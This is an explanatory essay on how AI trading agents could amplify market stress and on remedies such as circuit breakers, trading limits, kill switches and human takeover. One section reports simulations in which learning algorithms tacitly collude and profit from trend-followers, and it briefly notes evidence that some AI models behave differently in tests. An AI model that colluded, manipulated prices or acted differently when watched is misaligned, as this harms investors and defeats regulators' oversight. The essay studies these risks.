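Nobody appears to have published a figure for the money that AI agents move on their own authority. The closest evidence is a survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, summarised in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In October 2026, 80% of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could take actions within defined restrictions at 46% of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at only 2%. These are percentages of firms, not of money, and the agents may not be trading anything.

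Larger figures are available for the use of AI in investing, but they don't measure how much trading people have delegated to it. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that machine-learning algorithms carry out 60–70% of share trading in the United States. A program can use machine learning to predict prices and still trade only as its owner instructed. Kohli cites a survey of 938 American investors in which 62% had used AI tools for investment decisions, but investors can ask a tool for advice without letting it trade for them.

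Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to *Agents of change*, a June speech by Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England. She drew on a practitioners' review by the Financial Markets Standards Board for the speech, and thought the firms' caution could change quickly. She also said that shoppers mostly get recommendations from agents and then pay for things themselves.

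### Language models in a herding experiment

Investors herd when they ignore their own information and copy other people. In a 2009 experiment, 32 finance professionals traded an asset of unknown value. Each trader saw the earlier trades and a coloured signal that hinted at the value. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave the same task to four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

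| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the trader's own signal | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions in which other people's trades outweighed the signal | About 20% | 0–9% |

When the language models did ignore their signals, they usually traded against the crowd. They relied too much on their own signals, since other people's trades also contain information. Hansen and Lee then told the models how to maximise profit, and they began to herd when herding was profitable, though they still had some tendency to avoid it.

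This is good evidence that the models didn't tend to copy other traders. It is much weaker evidence about how they would behave in a crisis, because the experiment gave each trader a separate signal. In a banking scare, a million agents would read the same headlines and could all sell without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee recognise this and leave monoculture to other researchers.

In one variation, the models did about as well as before when green meant that the asset was probably valuable and red meant that it probably wasn't. With the colours swapped, they made very few rational decisions. People who relied on these models could all have made the same mistakes at the same time.

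According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether agents' decisions become more correlated under stress. It wouldn't be hard for researchers to give the same news to several hundred agents with different clients, once in a calm market and once in a falling one, and compare how closely the agents' trades match in each market.

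### Algorithms that learn to run

A mutual fund can suffer a run, as a bank can, because it may have to sell assets cheaply to pay investors who redeem their shares. In a paper for the European Central Bank, Anand and colleagues simulated a fund whose investors were AI agents. Some agents were language models, and others used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions, records the average payoff of each and increasingly chooses the best.

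The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough to survive if everyone left. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.2 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. Staying therefore pays 1.08 on average. If an investor gives each new result a weight of one fifth, one bad result cuts its estimate for staying from 1.08 to 0.86, and it switches to redeeming. It then rarely tries staying again, so the low estimate is unlikely to be corrected.

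The language models never redeemed when the fund was strong. With a fund of middling strength, where it makes sense to redeem only if the others do, the models were unpredictable. Identical copies with identical instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do. Agents that share a model therefore won't necessarily make the same decision, at least when two answers are equally reasonable.

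Giving each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made the models' decisions more alike. Similar decisions are easier to predict, but they don't necessarily make the fund safer, since the models could all leave.

In a later experiment, language models appeared much more prone to runs. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, put 15 copies of a model in charge of deposits at a simulated bank for 12 rounds. The bank would survive if they kept their money in it, but it failed in 77% of games. With four of the seven models tested, it failed every time. In a similar game with lenders who could refuse to renew a loan, the borrower defaulted 83% of the time. Bank failures fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition and bind themselves to stay, mainly because many of them committed early.

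The bank in this game visibly weakened from round to round, which may explain why these models withdrew more often than the ones in the ECB's experiment. The design may also exaggerate the danger. Each agent stated a probability of withdrawing, and a random draw then determined whether it did. An agent that stated 5% in every round would have had a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point. Fu and colleagues also chose conditions under which the bank could either survive or fail. As with the earlier simulation of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, the failure rate can't be used as a forecast for real banks.

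The choice of model also makes a big difference. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put language models in a simulated asset market and found that their behaviour varied widely. In a simulated election in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), five of the 104 agents held extreme opinions and never changed them. Average opinion moved towards theirs by about 2.8 points on a seven-point scale with three of the models, but by 0.9 with the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6. These shifts are relative to the start of each simulation, so some of the movement might have happened without the extremists.

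### When agents sell together

Kohli's October 2026 paper models the whole chain from advice to falling prices. Simulated agents manage portfolios of 20 American shares and check the risk every day. Half the agents hold less when prices swing more, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%.

In the simplest version of the model, selling by agents multiplies a fall in prices by the usual 1/(1 − κ). The loop gain, κ, has four parts:

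κ = agents' share of the market × proportion with a risk rule × sales per unit fall in price × effect of sales on price

Suppose agents hold 10% of the market, and half of that share belongs to agents with a risk rule. If a 1% fall in prices makes those agents sell 2% of what they hold, they sell 0.1% of the market. If that lowers prices by another 0.2%, then κ, the ratio of the further fall to the first, is 0.2, and the total fall is 1.25 times the original. With all else equal, κ would reach 1 when agents held half the market.

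The full simulation has no such runaway point, because doubling the sales less than doubles their effect on prices. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, agents lowered the market by at least 0.6% if they held 1% of it, and by at least 2.2% if they held 15%. This effect was about 1.5 to 2 times that of an automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, although the uncertainty is large.

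Feedback seems to have caused only a small part of these losses. Kohli's index for forecasting them worked just as well without the loop gain. The agents did most of the damage by selling at the same time, and much less by setting off further sales.

Model concentration didn't increase the market-wide losses either. When agents agree on which shares are best, they mostly sell some shares to buy others, which can distort the prices of individual companies but hardly moves the market as a whole. The market-wide losses come from the risk rules, which make everyone sell everything at once.

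A failure at one model provider does more damage when that provider serves a larger share of clients. Kohli fed false bad news to a single provider's agents for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false news reached every provider, the number of providers made almost no difference.

The remedies follow the same pattern.

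| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | None detectable |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limiting agents' trades once they exceed 20% of daily volume | 35% smaller |
| Giving agents' risk rules different settings | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

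Giving agents different settings works because they no longer all reach their limits on the same day. This helps most with rules that respond to price swings, while slower trading helps most with rules that respond to losses. Combining the two had no measurable cost for clients.

Kohli also replayed real share prices from past crises with simulated agents added. If agents had held 10% of the market in 2020, they would have deepened that year's crash of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. They didn't deepen the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, because they sold early and started buying again before the bottom.

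These numbers depend on the assumptions, as Kohli acknowledges. The agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models. Kohli represents other investors only through a formula for how prices respond, so none of them can decide to buy because prices have fallen too far. The finding about risk rules is more convincing than the exact percentages, since portfolio insurance worked in a similar way in 1987.

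### Speculators that exploit predictable traders

Agents might also learn to profit from other people's automatic trades. Leveraged funds have to buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and some investors choose to do the same. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which learning algorithms take advantage of such traders.

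In the simulations, good news raises the value of an asset, and several algorithms buy aggressively together. The price climbs past what the asset is worth, trend-followers buy because it is climbing, and the algorithms sell to them before the price falls back. The algorithms can't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they can plan ahead by predicting how today's trades will affect later prices. According to the abstract of *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, speculators can also coordinate on "negative" bubbles, which push a price too low.

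Simpler algorithms without the planning ability also learned to collude, by trading less aggressively than competitors would. In quiet markets, each one learned that trading more aggressively would make the others retaliate. In noisy markets, they stopped trading aggressively after a few bad results, much like the hot stove effect. In both cases the market became less liquid, which would make it more sensitive to a wave of forced sales.

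Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets because an algorithm can't distinguish a simulated market from a real one. This is only partly convincing because, although the algorithm may be the same, the simulated market is far simpler, and rivals there don't change their methods or call a regulator. The argument also fails for language models, since Breeden cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests. Nobody has shown that trading firms' algorithms do this in practice, and outsiders would struggle to check because they don't know which firms use which algorithms.

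### What regulators expect

The Bank of England's public warnings have become stronger over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that AI in financial markets currently posed no systemic risk, but that herding could become one (Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). When a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, the Bank replied in April that it was already running simulations (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)).

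Breeden warned in June that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis. By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee said two weeks later that it expects widespread use of agents to speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted. But the committee thinks agents have only limited use in systemically important functions so far, and it wants safeguards to grow along with agents' authority. Some financial firms already restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

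These are forecasts, and nobody appears to have traced a real crash or bank run to AI agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) refers to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups. But it attributes that autumn's rise in French government bond yields partly to a much older cause, hedge funds reducing their borrowing.

The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers in a simulated market to find out which design features cause herding. Breeden says this work can also examine whether markets need kill switches for faulty models. In October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance (Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026)).

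An easier step would be to add three questions to the next survey of financial firms: how much money their agents can move without approval, which AI models the agents use, and what makes the agents sell. The answers would replace some of the guesses in models like Kohli's.

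## What slows or breaks the loop, and what it costs

In Kohli's simulations, the remedies that worked slowed the agents' trades or gave their risk rules different settings. Similarly, nearly all remedies in shops, banks and data centres lower the loop gain, add a delay, make responses less alike or hand the decision to a person.

| What changes | Examples | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Purchase limits, retry budgets, forwarding limits | People with a real need get too little |
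| Speed | Trading halts, exponential backoff, notice periods for withdrawals | People rush to act before the delay starts |
| Similarity | Random retry times, different risk settings | Similar customers get different results by luck |
| Who decides | Remote assistants, staff who restart trading systems | The person is slow, out of practice or overwhelmed |

Lowering the gain helps most when the gain is already close to 1. An emergency cap on taxi fares protects passengers but raises the gain, because higher fares would have reduced demand.

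A delay alone doesn't reduce the total disturbance. At a gain of 0.9, the disturbance adds up to ten times the shock whether each round takes a second or a day. The delay helps only if the fear fades in the meantime or someone uses the time, for example to find a lender or disprove a rumour.

Variety has to be in the right place. In Kohli's simulations, it helped in the agents' risk rules but not in their opinions.

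### Trading halts and the magnet effect

American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 p.m.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a downward spiral in share prices to a bank run. A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive, as the five-second pause may have done in the Flash Crash, and gives borrowers time to find cash for margin calls. But it also stops people from selling when they urgently need money. People who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers it (the magnet effect).

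China in January 2016 is the usual example. Under a new rule, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. It hit both again on 7 January, and the market closed after about 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

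*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news and contributed to volatility. Poor economic news, a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders also contributed to the market's falls.

The thresholds were also very close together, so once trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further drop of two percentage points would stop it until the next day. The United States had already tried something similar, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote with advisers from large trading firms. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points (about 4.5%) in the Dow stopped trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, the index fell another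 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The industry concluded that the thresholds were too low and that their closeness may have added to the selling.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how a magnet effect can arise even if nobody panics. Their model has two groups of investors, who disagree about how fast dividends will grow. It works as follows:

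1. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. This keeps the price above what the pessimists alone would pay.
2. If the price falls to the threshold, the market closes for the rest of the day. An optimist who still had a loan could then lose everything before being able to sell.
3. The optimists therefore have to repay their loans by the time the market closes, which means selling shares to the pessimists at a price the pessimists will accept.
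4. Everyone knows this in advance, so the price drops as closure becomes more likely, and the drop makes closure more likely still.

Suppose the shares trade at $102 when there is no chance of closure, but the pessimists would pay only $95. If the chance of closure is q, the price is roughly 102 − 7q. If each $1 fall raises q by ten percentage points, that increase lowers the price by another $0.70. The gain is then 0.7, and bad news that initially lowers the price by $1 ends up lowering it by about $3.33. If each $1 fall raised q by more than about 14 points, the gain would exceed 1 and the price would keep falling until closure.

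These numbers are a simplification, but the model and the researchers' data both show volatility rising sharply near the threshold. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), adds that a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall. It hurts them if they trade mainly to share risk, as when a nervous investor sells to someone who can bear a loss. It can help them if they mostly speculate on mistaken beliefs, because it stops some of their bets.

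In the basic model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day. A borrower has much less to fear from a 15-minute halt, so the argument counts more against China's 7% threshold than against the American one.

### The four halts of March 2020

The United States adopted its current thresholds for halting stock trading after the Flash Crash. At the time of the crash, the first threshold was a 10% fall, which the market did not reach. The current thresholds first halted trading during the pandemic, four times in eight trading days.

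| Date in March 2020 | When the fall reached 7% | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12th | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16th | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18th | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that prices fell past 7% after every halt and stopped falling at levels with little relation to either threshold. This is a weak test because a magnet effect would appear in the minutes before a halt. Three of the four days had hardly any trading minutes before the halt, and S&P 500 futures had already fallen by their 5% overnight limit. Prices approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March. The group also had no data on the 20% threshold, which is the most worrying one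 under the model.

Researchers at the WFE, a trade body for exchanges, found in detailed trading records from the same four days that selling pressure eased after trading resumed. They also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports a more mixed result. Prices swung more just after the market reopened, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but people bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

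Short trading halts with widely spaced thresholds therefore seem to do little harm and may help. A threshold that closes the market for the day is riskier, especially if everyone has just seen from a smaller fall how near it is.

### Slowing down messages

A forwarding limit reduces how much a rumour multiplies each time people pass it on. In April 2020 WhatsApp cut the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from five to one, if the message had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards.

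Suppose one reader in ten forwards a rumour to five chats, each with four new readers. The gain is 0.1 × 5 × 4 = 2, so each round of forwarding reaches twice as many new people as the last. If ten people get the original message, the first five rounds reach 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 people. The limit then restricts forwarding to one chat, which cuts the gain to 0.4. The rumour reaches only about 210 more people after that. Without the limit, it would have reached another 4,480 in the next three rounds alone.

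WhatsApp reported that the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70%. The company's figure covers true messages as well as false ones, and it misses text that people copied into a new message, which restarts the count. De Freitas Melo and colleagues (2019) simulated WhatsApp's earlier limit of five chats, using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that it could delay a rumour considerably but not stop a very contagious one. The limit also slows a correct flood warning as much as a false one, which may do the most harm to people without other sources of news.

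Some platforms instead ask people to think before they share. In 2020, Twitter began asking users whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it, and reported that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40% more often. In an experiment that year, Pennycook and colleagues asked Americans to judge the accuracy of one headline before they saw others about COVID-19. This nearly tripled the difference between their willingness to share true and false headlines. But when Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, they found no effect among the first 701 participants, and only a small one after adding 882 more. A prompt delays users by a few seconds, and those who see it during every emergency will probably learn to dismiss it.

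Crisis laws give officials some influence over platforms, though they mostly work slowly. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can require very large platforms to assess and reduce their contribution to a serious threat to public security or health, but only if a board of national regulators recommends it. The measures last up to three months and can be extended by three more, and each platform chooses how to comply. During a threat to public safety, health or national security, Britain's Online Safety Act lets a minister direct the regulator, Ofcom, to make platforms publish a statement about their response.

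Neither power suits a rumour that spreads in an afternoon, as the false name did after the Southport murders. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms prepare their own crisis plans and set up a direct channel for the police. This could work faster, because a company can follow its plan without waiting for an order. But a faster response would also make it easier to suppress a true report that officials had not yet confirmed or did not like.

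### A kill switch for trading agents

A kill switch stops a system entirely. European and British rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their waiting orders at once. The losses at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, show why this matters. In August 2012, faulty software made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. According to the SEC, staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing new code from seven servers where it was working properly.

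The market-wide switch that the Bank of England is studying would be much broader. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

In a separate proposal, members of the House of Lords asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI throughout the country (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The government refused, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere (BBC report, quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). That objection is weaker for a financial market, because a London exchange can refuse an agent's orders wherever its model runs.

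It isn't clear who should use the switch. An exchange can act fastest, but it sees only its own market and may not know which orders come from AI agents. Business Quarter notes that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. An AI company could turn off a faulty model everywhere, but this would also cut off customers who use it for something else. A regulator can look across markets but would probably take longer to decide. One workable arrangement would be for exchanges to block agents on a signal agreed in advance and for the regulator to decide when to restart them.

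A fall in prices would be a poor signal, because prices also fall when the news is bad and the agents are right to sell. A better signal might combine the agents' share of the selling with how closely their trades match. Even then, false alarms could outnumber real ones. If agents cause a meltdown on one trading day in 2,500 (about once in ten years) and the detector wrongly goes off on one day in 500, it will give about five false alarms for every real one.

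Stopping the agents would also stop those that were buying, much as the market makers' safeguards took buyers out of the market in the Flash Crash. Allowing agents only to reduce their positions would be no better in a falling market, because they could sell but not buy.

People who depend on an agent could lose money even if a kill switch saved the market. Suppose an agent adds collateral to its owner's account whenever a loan needs it. If the switch stops the agent but not the lender's liquidation software, the owner loses the position. Members of an expert group that advises the Bank of England also worried that a kill switch could block payments across the financial system, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They added that agents may act too fast for existing kill switches and circuit breakers.

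Slowing the agents down, as Kohli's trading limits did, looks safer than stopping them. Payments and collateral could run on a separate system that follows simple standing instructions and stays on. Shutting a model off would then be a last resort, used only when it is plainly malfunctioning.

### Why people do badly when they take over

Handing control to a person often fails, though it seems the most natural safeguard. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator responsible for the situations that nobody knew how to program.

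Bainbridge's examples came mostly from industrial plants, but the difficulties she described apply elsewhere. Operators who no longer do the work by hand lose the skill. They also find it hard to watch a screen closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. And they lose track of what the process is doing, which they need to know to correct it. In plants with manual control, she wrote, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over after an alarm doesn't have that time. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the operator finds out late, when the problem is at its worst.

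Better automation gives operators less practice. Suppose a robotaxi company has a surge of requests for help once every two years. An assistant who works 40 of the week's 168 hours would be on duty for about a quarter of these surges, or about one every eight years. Most assistants would therefore have no experience of a real surge when one came.

Even well-prepared people take time to act. In March 2020 the exchanges opened a conference call before each halt, and staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange listened in so that they could stop futures trading manually. They still took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded. Breeden doubts that a person can realistically check every action of an autonomous agent. In a market where agents trade many times a second, a person can at most set limits beforehand and decide when to restart trading.

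Staffing has to allow for the largest number of requests that could arrive together, and for staff who can't get to work because of the same emergency. A company could train people from other departments to handle the simplest requests, which costs less than keeping a full reserve on duty. Drills should include a slow backup system, missing information, repeat callers and a decision that nobody on the shift is sure they have authority to make, and some should be unannounced. A drill takes people off their normal work, and one on a live system can cause the failure it is supposed to prevent, as Twitter's traffic test did.

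### A stress test that includes people's reactions

An ordinary stress test applies a shock and checks whether the system survives, usually assuming that people carry on as before. The MWCB Working Group, for example, recommended that important trading firms take part in a yearly test of market-wide halts. After the simulated halt, they would send orders "in a manner consistent with their usual trading behavior". This checks whether the software works but leaves out how a real halt would change what traders do.

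The Bank of England has run simulations with several rounds, in which financial firms say how they would react, learn what the others did, and react again. A similar method would work for services the public uses. For example, a bank could use it to test whether its app would recover from a rumour that customers can't get their money.

The app can handle 20,000 logins every ten minutes and normally receives 10,000. In the test, the rumour brings 30,000 extra attempts in the first ten minutes, so 20,000 fail. Let k be the average number of new attempts that each failed attempt causes in the next ten minutes. Some come from the same customer trying again, and others from friends who hear that the app is down. If F attempts fail in one round, the next round has 10,000 + kF attempts, of which

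10,000 + kF − 20,000 = kF − 10,000

fail, or none if that is negative.

| New attempts per failed attempt, k | Round 1 failures | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 10,800 | 4,040 |
| 1.6 | 20,000 | 22,000 | 25,200 | 30,320 |

The app recovers if k is below 1.5 and gets steadily worse if k is above 1.5. In a test based on how calm customers behave, k might be 0.8 and the app would pass easily.

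The bank therefore has to measure k, in four steps:

1. It uses its records of past outages to estimate how often customers try again, and how many customers who don't normally log in at that hour turn up.
2. During small outages, it randomly shows customers different messages, such as "try again later" or one that explains the fault and gives a time for the next update. It then compares how many come back.
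3. It runs an exercise with volunteers and its own call-centre staff. After each round, the volunteers see how many logins failed and what other volunteers posted, then choose whether to retry, phone, move their money or wait.
4. It repeats the calculation with k at twice the measured value, because volunteers know that their savings are safe.

If k is 1.6, the bank can get the app to recover either by writing a clearer message that brings k below 1.5 or by raising capacity from 20,000 logins to a little over 21,250. The message is cheaper, but the bank can be more confident that adding servers will work, because it can't be sure how people will interpret a message when they're frightened.

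The doubling in the last step is a guess, and a better figure would have to come from a real scare. The exercise could itself cause a scare if a volunteer's screenshot of the fake outage spread, so the bank should mark every screen as a test and warn its regulator beforehand. It should also count the customers who chose to move their money, because an outage can start a run even if the app recovers within an hour.
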